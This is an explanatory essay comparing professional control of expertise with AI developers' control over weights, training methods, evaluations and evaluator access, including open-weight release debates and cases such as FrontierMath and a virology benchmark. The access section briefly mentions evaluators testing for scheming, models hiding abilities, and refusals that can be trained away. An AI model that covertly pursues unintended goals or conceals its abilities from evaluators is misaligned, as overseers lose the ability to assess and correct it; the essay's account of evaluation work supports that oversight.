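# Control of AI capability knowledge by AI developers, compared with professional control of expertise, and the dispute over open-weight release

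## Professional control of expertise and the knowledge held by AI labs

The companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, often called AI labs, decide who may use those models, who may test them, and what the public learns about how they work and what they can do. An AI model is a large computer program whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever holds the weights can run and modify the model. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, while others put them online for anyone to download. Developers, outside researchers and governments have argued over these choices since at least 2019, when OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, released its text-generating model GPT-2 in stages.

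Disputes over who may hold and use expert knowledge are much older than computers. For more than a century, physicians and lawyers have decided, with state backing, who may practise and who may judge their work. Sociologists and economists disagree about why states allow this and who benefits. Their terms are useful for describing what AI developers do, whether or not one accepts the comparison with the professions.

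### Licences, examinations and the right to practise

Occupational closure is the process by which an occupation limits entry to people it recognises as qualified, usually by requiring a degree, an examination and a licence. A physician needs all three, and anyone who treats patients without a licence breaks the law. Some laws protect only a title, so unlicensed people may do the work but not use the title. Other laws, including those covering medicine and legal practice, reserve the work itself. Economics has neither protection. As the American judge Richard Posner pointed out in *The Material Basis of Jurisprudence* (1993), anyone can take a job as an economist and call themselves one.

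Posner adds that private restrictions seldom last long without some help from government. For example, accrediting law schools does little to limit entry unless the licensing authority rejects graduates of unaccredited schools. California did not reject them when he was writing, and unaccredited schools had a significant presence there. But the state's bar exam was unusually hard, so examiners had taken over much of the schools' role in limiting the number of lawyers.

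Professions control more than entry. The sociologist Eliot Freidson (1989), in *Theory and the Professions*, defines a profession as an occupation whose members control recruitment, training and their own work. Where this control is complete, only members may supervise and evaluate the work. Freidson distinguishes professions from skilled crafts by where people learn. Craft workers learn mostly on the job, while professionals learn formal theory in schools, from teachers who belong to the profession. Because these teachers do not earn their living from practice, they have time for research. A profession can therefore produce its own innovations, while a craft has to keep defending itself against methods that outsiders invent.

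### Jurisdiction and abstract knowledge

Barbers and taxi drivers often need licences too, but barbers are not expected to take over neighbouring fields, as some occupations do. *The System of Professions* (1988), by the sociologist Andrew Abbott, sets out to explain how this happens. Abbott calls an occupation's recognised claim to a kind of work its jurisdiction. *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, his 1986 article on lawyers in England and the United States, had already argued that earlier scholars paid too much attention to how professions organise themselves and too little to the work they do. Professions compete for work, and he thinks this competition determines their history.

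*The professions as an object of study* (2008), a commentary on Abbott's book, quotes at length his argument that abstract knowledge gives a profession its advantage. Any occupation can obtain a licence or write a code of ethics, he says, but only one with a body of abstract theory can redefine a problem so that it falls within its own field. Medicine did this with alcoholism, mental illness, hyperactivity in children and obesity. These had not always been considered medical problems, but a general theory of disease could be extended to cover them all.

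A profession's jurisdiction can also shrink when a new technology or a change in social habits weakens its hold on its work. Such changes can also create work that no profession yet claims, as computers did. A review of Abbott's book, *The system of professions*, describes two ways that contests over work end. Psychotherapists took over work from the clergy, while lawyers and accountants negotiated a division of labour.

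### Medicine's autonomy

Freidson made his name with *Profession of Medicine* (1970), which examined how physicians had come to answer to almost nobody outside their own ranks. *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited* (Wolinsky, 1988) reconstructs his account in two steps. First, an occupation shows that its work is reliable and valuable. It can do most of this itself by founding an association, setting educational requirements and adopting a code of ethics. Then someone with power has to grant it legal autonomy, which depends on the public believing, correctly or not, that the occupation puts service first.

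Wolinsky dates the grant to American medicine to about 1910, when the Flexner report documented how far medical practice lagged behind medical knowledge. Organised medicine promised to close the gap and received a near-monopoly over health care in exchange. Since the privilege comes from outside the profession, the profession can lose it. In *Profession of Medicine*, a review written almost forty years after Freidson's book, Liam Donaldson stresses that autonomy depends on "the tolerance and protection of the state".

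Freidson thought professional autonomy had a flaw that doctors' good character could not fix. Nobody outside an autonomous profession can regulate it, so if its members are lenient with one another, patients have no other protection. Over time, he wrote, medicine had developed "a self-deceiving vision of the objectivity and reliability of its knowledge".

Other sociologists believed that medicine was already losing its position. Marie Haug argued from the 1970s on that computerised symptom assessment, a better educated public and self-help groups were weakening physicians' monopoly of knowledge. Freidson answered that new knowledge keeps replacing whatever becomes public, and that members of the profession decide what goes into the computer and have the training to interpret its output. John McKinlay pointed instead to physicians who had become employees and worked under rules they had not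 made. Freidson granted much of that, but noted that these physicians took their orders from other physicians. In his view, individual doctors had lost autonomy but the profession had kept it. Wolinsky sides with Freidson partly because average physician income rose from $41,800 in 1970 to $119,500 in 1986, a gain even after inflation. That is evidence against seeing doctors as ordinary wage labourers, though a well-paid employee may still have little say over the work.

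### Protecting the public or protecting income

Professions justify restricting who can practice on the grounds that it protects clients. Most patients cannot tell a good surgeon from a bad one. Buyers who cannot judge quality will assume that every seller is about average and choose the cheapest. Better practitioners, who cost more to train, cannot recover the expense, so they leave or cut corners, and quality falls across the whole market. A minimum standard for entry stops this decline. The economist Hayne Leland formalized this argument in 1979.

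Posner attributes the same reasoning to imaginary weavers in twelfth-century France to show what other purposes it can serve. Their guild has a charter from the local duke that bans all other linen from the duchy, and the guild gives him some of its best cloth every year. Without competitors, the weavers can charge a high price, but each of them would profit by making more cloth than the others. So the guild forbids night work, limits the number of apprentices and makes them serve for years at low wages. These rules restrict supply. They also look like guarantees of craftsmanship, and to some extent they are, because the guild's linen is good. It is better and more expensive than many buyers would choose if they had an alternative. Posner claims that American lawyers ran a similar cartel, an arrangement among sellers to limit competition and keep prices up, and that it began to weaken in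 the 1960s.

Posner took up the subject again in *Professionalisms* (1998), a lecture he gave in November 1997, which focuses more on what he calls professional mystique. He argues that a group earns its privileges because other people believe it has special knowledge, and that they may be wrong. In medieval Italy, for example, physicians enjoyed high prestige with almost no effective treatments. Posner lists nine techniques for sustaining such a belief, including obscure language, demanding educational requirements, a pretence of altruism and hostility to rival services. Another is resistance to setting knowledge down in a form that untrained people could apply, and he imagined computerised diagnosis and AI eventually eroding the positions of physicians and lawyers by making their knowledge available in that form. He argues that the more a profession relies on these techniques, the weaker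 its knowledge is likely to be, since it has more to conceal. But he concedes that modern medicine had both mystique and real knowledge, so using the techniques doesn't prove that a profession's knowledge is weak.

Long training, high fees, codes of ethics and a ban on outsiders fit the public-protection account and the cartel account equally well. Comparing places with different rules would provide more useful evidence. If a strict state has fewer botched operations than a lax one, and its higher prices have not left patients untreated, then the restrictions protect patients as their defenders claim. It would also help to know how closely a restriction matches the danger to clients. A rule meant to protect clients should not cover work that outsiders do equally well, and Posner's examples of such rivalry are accountants who give tax advice and pharmacists who might prescribe. The rule should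 also matter less to a large corporation, which can judge its lawyers, than to someone hiring a lawyer for the first time. A profession that fights hardest over safe and lucrative work, or rarely disciplines its own members, looks more like a cartel, as the weavers did. Finally, if a milder rule, such as a public certificate that clients were free to ignore, kept quality as high at a lower price, protecting the public would not explain the ban.

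Neither man had that evidence. Posner suspected that the lawyers' cartel did more harm than good but said that he could not prove it. Freidson thought that professions rarely live up to their claims, but he complained that researchers knew a fair amount about professional associations and schools and far less about what professionals do at work, which determines whether the claims are true. Professionals dominated the interpretation of the available data. He wanted outsiders to observe the work firsthand.

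### Knowledge-control regimes

Licensing restricts who may practise a profession more than it restricts access to the knowledge involved. Anyone may buy a surgery textbook, but the law bars unqualified readers from performing surgery. Other arrangements control knowledge more directly. Stephen Hilgartner, who studied the Human Genome Project, uses the term "knowledge-control regime" for any set of rules and practices that determines who may have, use or pass on knowledge.

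Patient confidentiality is an everyday example. If a patient tells a therapist about a drinking problem, the therapist may use the information in treatment but has a duty not to repeat it to the patient's employer. The employer ordinarily has no right to demand it, and the patient remains free to tell anyone. The regime consists of the different rights and duties these people have concerning the same fact.

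*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's doctoral study of how AI researchers share their work, borrows the concept and adds examples such as military classification, patents and Creative Commons licences. A regime can rest on law or on custom alone, and some regimes, such as academic publishing, exist to spread knowledge. Researchers who publish a paper at an AI conference can insist that people who use their ideas cite them, but they cannot stop the use. By custom, researchers were also expected to post the software behind a published paper so that others could check the results. Shevlane observes that the best description of a trained model is the model itself, so a scientist who shares it for checking also hands over a working machine that strangers can use for other purposes.

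### Four things a lab can withhold

The weights, a very large file, are the most obvious thing for a developer to withhold. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can, without the developer's help, run the model in private, study its inner workings, and train it further so that it stops refusing certain requests.

Training methods are distinct from the weights and include the data, the code, the order of the steps and the many things the developer tried without success. Somebody who knew them and could pay for the computing power could build a comparable model without copying any weights. Downloading the weights does not reveal what text the model was trained on or how the developer produced a particular skill.

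A lab can also keep its evaluation knowledge to itself, meaning the tests, methods and results used to judge a model's abilities and risks. Sometimes a developer has a good technical reason to hide a test, because questions that appear online can end up in the next model's training data, and a correct answer then shows only that the model memorized it. But secrecy also makes it harder for others to check the developer's claims about its own product, including a claim that it is too dangerous to release. Capability knowledge includes both knowledge of what a model can do, such as test results, and knowledge of how that ability was produced, such as training methods.

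The last of the four is permission to use a capability. A model that can find security flaws in software may still refuse to do so for ordinary customers. Under verified access, the developer can relax the refusal for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. This is one form of structured access, in which the developer lets people use a model without giving them the weights, and controls who uses it and what they do with it.

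Developers can combine these freely. One may publish its weights but disclose nothing about its training data, while another may describe its methods in a long technical paper but withhold the weights. A third may give outside testers access on condition that they do not publish their findings.

### Open-weight and closed models

"Open" and "closed" refer only to a model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through a service run by the developer or by a company it has authorised, such as a cloud provider. Whoever runs the service can still monitor, refuse or revoke use after release.

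| After release, can the developer… | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| see how people use it? | Yes, for requests that its service records | Only when people use the developer's own hosted copy |
| refuse a dangerous request? | Yes, and it can change the rules at any time | Only through refusals trained in beforehand, which users can train away |
| cut off a user? | Yes, though a banned user may return under another name | No; a licence gives it grounds to sue, but the copy still works |
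| repair a fault? | Yes, for everyone at once | It can publish a new version, which users may ignore |
| withdraw the model? | Yes | No |

A developer's control over a closed model is incomplete. The developer cannot take back an answer that a user has already received, and users can collect answers in bulk to train another model, a practice called distillation. The control that lets a developer withdraw a dangerous model can also hurt people who mean no harm, because the developer can raise prices or retire a version that a hospital or research group depends on.

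Developers have to make most of the important decisions about an open-weight model before release, because they cannot recall the copies afterwards. Much of the argument therefore concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Users get a model that nobody can take away and that they can run without sending private data to another company. Researchers can repeat an experiment years later on the same weights.

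### The questions to ask of each case

A dispute between American lawyers and accountants is a useful comparison for the AI cases because the people who controlled the rule also had an interest in it. Nnona (2006), in *Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History*, describes how accountants moved from the 1980s into consulting and then towards joint firms that would offer legal services. A model rule of the American Bar Association (ABA) was an obstacle because it forbade lawyers to share fees with non-lawyers. The ABA set up a commission, which consulted consumer groups and other professions and recommended lifting the ban in July 2000. Its House of Delegates rejected the proposal the same month and declared fee-sharing "inconsistent with the core values of the legal profession".

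Lawyers kept control of law firms, but an appeal to core values cannot establish whether clients were better off as a result. The accountants' best argument had been their success with joint firms abroad. The Enron scandal of late 2001 and the accounting scandals that followed weakened their campaign by damaging their credibility.

Five questions sort out an episode like this one, and they carry over to disputes about AI models:

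- What did the developer, or whoever was in charge, control: weights, training methods, tests and results, or permission to use a capability?
- On what stated ground?
- Who decided, and could anyone overrule them?
- Who gained, whether in safety, money or standing?
- What weakened the control? It might be a rival open-weight model, or an independent replication, in which outsiders try to reproduce a developer's model or claimed result without its help.

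## Methods, results and tests that labs keep private

### The GPT-4 report

The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which OpenAI published when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, contains a good deal about what the model could do but very little about how the company built it. The report describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in a public paper in 2017. OpenAI trained the model to predict the next piece of text, using public and licensed data, and then refined it with human feedback on its answers. The report gives no further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, computing power, data or training method.

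OpenAI attributed all these omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", without saying which reason applied to which omission. Both could apply to the training method, since publishing it would help competitors and people with harmful aims build a similar model. Outsiders therefore can't tell from this explanation how much OpenAI would have published if safety had been its only concern.

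OpenAI also promised to share more with additional third parties. They would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness, but OpenAI would make the final decision.

### Publication review at Google DeepMind

Google published the Transformer, the design that GPT-4 used, but by 2025 some Google researchers doubted that the company would release such work again. That spring the *Financial Times* interviewed current and former staff of Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one who could not imagine the lab releasing the Transformer work "for general use now". DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication.

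According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind blocked the publication of papers that contained sensitive information about its Gemini models and comparisons that made Gemini look bad. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the lab also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

DeepMind's defence, as the blogger Berkowitz summarises it, is that early review saves researchers from wasting effort on work they cannot publish, and that the lab still publishes hundreds of papers a year. That total does not show whether the papers most useful to competitors are among those published.

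The commercial motive is clearest for the unflattering comparisons. A table in which Gemini loses reveals no dangerous techniques or test answers, so suppressing it mainly protects the product's reputation. The six-month embargo also looks commercial, because it gives the company a useful head start over competitors. The motive for withholding research on OpenAI's weaknesses is harder to judge, because attackers can exploit a published flaw and security researchers often warn the owner before they tell the public. Nearly all of this evidence comes from interviews with current and former staff.

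Fortune (2026) also reported that DeepMind has organised itself more tightly around improving and selling Gemini. Some researchers think this has displaced open-ended science, although departing staff also had large cash offers from rivals. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reports that companies across the industry now withhold research they might once have shared, which slows the exchange of ideas between them. DeepMind's scientists work for the company that sells the product, whereas in Freidson's account of the professions, researchers teach in professional schools and do not earn their living from practice.

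### Research on jobs at OpenAI

Research by OpenAI's economists on how AI affects work would give a competitor little to copy. Still, four people familiar with the matter told *WIRED* in 2025 that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. They said this had contributed to at least two people leaving the team, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope.

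One of the two was Tom Cunningham, who left that September. According to *WIRED*'s sources, he wrote in a farewell message of a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm" (eWeek, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*). He now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*).

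OpenAI has since published some unwelcome findings, so it does not suppress all of them. National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs* reports an estimate by OpenAI economists that 18 percent of jobs face a high near-term risk from AI. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, OpenAI promises to share data on economic change widely and warns against both overstating immediate disruption and understating the long-run impact. But the accusation was about unpublished work, so these publications cannot refute it.

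If the four sources are right, OpenAI was protecting its standing with the public and legislators, which is a commercial motive in a broad sense. Safety and test validity would not explain reluctance to publish a forecast of job losses, because such a forecast would not help anyone build a weapon or invalidate a test.

### Measuring what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic attempt to measure disclosure across the industry. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models that other products run on. Stanford HAI announced the index's third and latest edition in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* on December 9, 2025.

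*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) measures transparency with 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company discloses enough about its flagship model. The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on six more, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, from public information. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. The companies could then correct the record or disclose more, and the average score rose by almost ten points during this stage.

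The 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14.

| Part of the index | Examples of what it covers | Points available | Average | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | training data, computing power, code, cost | 34 | 9.2 | 0 to 34 |
| Model | architecture, access, test results, release | 30 | 13.8 | 5 to 28 |
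| Downstream | usage, monitoring, rules for users | 36 | 17.8 | 7 to 33 |

Most of what OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report belongs to the upstream part, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned three points at most. Companies disclose more about test results, but the results are hard to check. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' abilities, but only two, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about abilities than risks because good ability scores help sell a model, while publishing a risk could expose the company to lawsuits.

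Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell 17 points from 58 in 2024, after rising from 37 in 2023. The latest fall reflects changes in the index as well as in the companies. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made others stricter and kept only nine unchanged. They also added four companies, all of which scored below average. Fewer companies wrote their own reports, and self-written reports scored about twice as high as those the researchers compiled.

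Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower in 2025, so the newcomers cannot account for the whole decline. The most convincing evidence is in individual answers. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs had put its training data at 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then stopped giving a figure. Meta had reported 16,000 Nvidia chips for the model scored in 2024. For Llama 4, the model scored in 2025, it gave the type of chip and the total hours but not the number of chips.

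Some companies explained why they withheld information. For 27 indicators, Anthropic wrote that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google gave both commercial and security reasons. It withheld the total cost of its model as confidential business information. For training data, it cited the risk of poisoning, in which an attacker plants material where the developer will collect it. It argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors infer its approach and help attackers reverse-engineer the model. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from revealing what data their models were trained on.

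IBM disclosed everything in the upstream part, so a business can disclose this information. But IBM put the total cost of its small Granite model at about $10 million, so it had far less to lose than a company that spent many times that developing its methods. The developers whose models probably took the most computing power to train also disclosed the least about that computing power.

Developers that release their models' weights often keep other information private. The five developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than the eight developers of closed ones, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all finished in the bottom half. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's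 weights, data and training code. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that most developers do not release their training code, which makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results.

A high transparency score does not mean that a model is good or safe. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out that a system can perform well while its maker discloses little, or perform badly while its maker discloses a lot. A company earns a point for describing how it protects its weights from theft, whether or not the protection is effective. A change log earns as many points as a list of the main sources of licensed data. All 13 companies publish a change log, but only IBM publishes the list.

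### The case for and against secret tests

Developers and independent testers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method. A model may score well because it has memorised the answers. A developer who can see the test may also raise the score without training on its questions, by choosing training material that resembles them or keeping whichever version of the model scores best. Hiding the questions from the public does not prevent this if the developer has a copy.

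Some test questions are hazardous in themselves. To find out whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus, a tester needs difficult questions with correct answers, and those answers could help a person trying to grow one.

However, outsiders have to take the score on a secret test on trust. They cannot see whether the questions measure what the test's name suggests, whether the answer key is right, or whether the test is so easy that a high score means little. This is already a problem in biology. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, examined how labs evaluate whether their models could help with biological weapons. Benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. They were the only type of evaluation whose results outsiders could clearly interpret, because sample questions are usually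 available. For the other types, the labs had published too little to show what a given level of performance meant.

Publishing a few sample questions makes up for some of what is lost when a test is kept secret. Another partial remedy is to have someone other than the developer hold and run the test, provided that person is independent and the developer has not seen the answers.

### FrontierMath

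Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but the public learned this only in December, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark for its new model, o3.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch AI would keep private. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement, although the contract had allowed Epoch AI to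 tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made the affair public. Epoch AI replied there that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. According to The Decoder, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI also conceded that the organisation should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership from the start.

The verbal promise was weak protection. It covered training, but did not obviously stop OpenAI from using the problems to decide which version of a model to keep. The 50 reserved problems would have been a better safeguard, but Epoch AI was still preparing them in January 2025. According to All Global News' *AI Benchmarking Group Under Fire for OpenAI Funding Disclosure Delay*, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, personally believed that the o3 score was legitimate, but said that Epoch AI could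 not vouch for it before running its own evaluation.

Even an honest score was hard for outsiders to interpret, because they could not see the problems and so could not tell whether o3 had solved the easier or the harder ones. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called bruce pointed to Glazer's remark that some of the problems were much easier than others, at about the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students.

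Test validity is a good reason to keep the problems off the internet, but also to keep them from OpenAI, whose score would attract the most attention. Safety was not at issue, since the solution to a mathematics problem endangers nobody. Epoch AI said OpenAI's ownership was normal for commissioned work, but did not explain why OpenAI's role had to stay confidential. It had approached several other possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay. The arrangement gave OpenAI an advantage over competitors that could not study the same problems, whether or not OpenAI ever used it.

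### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, had a stronger case for secrecy. In its Virology Capabilities Test, test-takers must work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 experts submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who wrote them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which included an image.

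SecureBio then gave virologists questions matched to their specialities, and they averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent on the whole test and beat 94 percent of the virologists on the questions they had answered. SecureBio's explanation is that each correct answer records a consensus among a few experts, and that models trained on a whole field's writings are good at finding that consensus. It also found questions on which the models' answers consistently differed from the answer key. Either could be wrong, and virologists who cannot see the questions cannot help determine which.

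TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic as saying that major labs share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Sharing it lets the labs test a model before release, when a bad result could still change their plans. It also gives the questions to the companies whose models the test is meant to evaluate, as happened with FrontierMath.

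Keeping these questions off the internet clearly helps preserve the test's validity, because a question that nobody can answer by searching the web becomes searchable as soon as someone posts the answer. The safety argument for keeping them private is weaker than the subject suggests. SecureBio left out the material it considered excessively hazardous, and the remaining methods are standard ones that laboratories use every day for beneficial research. Still, the same troubleshooting advice could help someone with a dangerous project. Safety is a stronger reason for privacy in the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, another benchmark in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), because biosecurity experts chose its pathogens for their potential use as weapons.

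A commercial motive is less evident. SecureBio does not sell a competing model, and Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a charitable grant of $37,000 for a study of how groups of experts perform on the test. The grant covers only that study, not the whole benchmark.

In November 2026, Beam's developer reported results on the virology test, using only the questions without images. It said the full test had 279 questions, 172 of which need an image, leaving 107 text-only questions. SecureBio's original version had 101. The test has evidently changed, and readers who cannot see either version do not know whether it became harder or easier, which makes the scores hard to compare.

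SecureBio addresses part of this problem by running the tests itself. It posts all its model scores on a public dashboard and uses identical settings for each evaluation. Readers can therefore compare models without relying on each developer's own figures, though they still have to trust SecureBio about the questions.

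## Who may test a closed model

SecureBio can run its virology test on any model it can access, but before a closed model is released, the developer decides which outsiders get access. After release, anyone can buy access, but ordinary customers get the model with its refusals, filters and usage limits in place. If the model refuses to answer a question about viruses, a customer cannot tell whether it is unable to answer or its safeguards blocked the answer.

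In Freidson's account, a profession with complete control over its work lets only its own members evaluate it. AI companies do let outsiders evaluate unreleased models, but the company largely sets the terms, choosing who evaluates the model, what they may see and how long they have.

### The terms of an invitation

Nonprofits, companies and government bodies all test closed models. METR, a nonprofit, tests for dangerous abilities and measures how well models carry out substantial tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, and the company Irregular specialises in cybersecurity. Britain and the United States have government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* also invited individual researchers to apply,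 and OpenAI chose among them.

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the final model and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. It could also read the raw chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers. In exchange, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report. METR disclosed the approval requirement at the top of the report, but readers do not know whether the review changed anything.

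In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI gave confidentiality and factual accuracy as its reasons for such reviews. Both are reasonable, since an evaluator may have seen trade secrets or made mistakes. But a company can point out errors without the power to block publication, and communications departments do not usually check for trade secrets.

OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts. One requires evaluators to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research, and makes the outputs of unreleased models and the contract's terms confidential. Another exempts non-commercial research on publicly available versions. This exemption is least useful for the most revealing tests, which need a version without safeguards, because developers do not normally sell one. The same excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets,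 but by then the company has usually replaced the model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) found that evaluators generally work under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. Some companies do not name their evaluators.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although it accepts access and tokens from AI companies, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Refusing money removes one conflict of interest, but METR still depends on companies to invite it back. That dependence gives an evaluator a reason to avoid disputes with a company, including over how much the evaluator may see.

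A developer can also refuse access to a government body. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release (*Financial Times*, cited in Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The decision worried British officials. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only a week earlier.

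AISI could not insist, because testing in Britain is voluntary. The month before, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports.

### Three levels of access

"Access" can mean very different things, so *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of it. Each level covers what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they have.

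With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers but cannot look inside the model. They still get much more than a customer does. The developer gives them versions from different stages of training, a "helpful-only" version that has not learned to refuse, and the raw chain of thought. Evaluators can switch the safety filters on and off. The developer also shares the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), a list of safeguards and some basic facts about the training data. Evaluators can then find out whether the model would give useful help with a dangerous task if its safeguards failed. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was mostly of this kind.

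At this level, the developer can make statements about its own test results without showing them. In one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but METR could not verify this.

Grey-box access also lets evaluators fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. They can then test whether someone could bring out a dangerous ability with a little more training, which prompting alone cannot show. This matters most if the developer lets its customers fine-tune the model. Evaluators can also see how the safety filters respond and what probability the model gave each token in an answer.

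These probabilities help evaluators measure rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has about a 99 percent chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who has the probability of each successive token can multiply them to calculate how likely that exact answer is, even if the model never produces it. The total probability of the harmful content is at least this high, because the model could express the same thing in other words.

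White-box access lets evaluators see and change the activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it works, and use gradients, which measure how small changes inside the model affect its output. The developer also gives them full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. Evaluators can then investigate whether the model is hiding an ability, for instance by altering its activations to see whether a skill appears that was missing from its ordinary answers. Charnock and colleagues count a limited view of the activations as a grey-box method, but changing them requires white-box access. As of January 2026, researchers had shown the value of such techniques on open-weight models, but outside evaluators had not yet tried them on a closed one.

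The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues explain that this can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". They match these standards to black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively, which makes black-box access the minimum, but they acknowledge that the Code allows other readings. They add that meeting one of the first two standards does not guarantee compliance. In their view, companies could provide grey-box access now, and some have already offered parts of it, such as fine-tuning and token probabilities.

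The Code is more definite about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. But AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but can rarely design a new one, fix one that fails or repeat a surprising result, so they may miss a dangerous ability. Developers answer that long evaluations delay releases, and that a model can change so much in 20 days that the results no longer apply to it. A short retest of the final version would solve much of the second problem.

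Deeper access is more useful to some researchers than to others. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) analysed published research and interviewed AI researchers. They found that lack of access often limited researchers' work, but that the kind of access needed varied greatly by field. Someone studying how a chatbot answers medical questions may need only its answers and a version that stays the same, while someone studying how it stores medical facts needs its activations. Bucknall and Trager recommend a "research API", a service that would let outsiders use the functions their work requires while the company keeps the weights.

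### The security case for limits

Developers worry that the access evaluators need could also expose trade secrets or enable attacks. Charnock and colleagues explain that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and that a description of the training data could help a competitor. A person who evaluates several companies' models may unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version of a model to plan a cyberattack.

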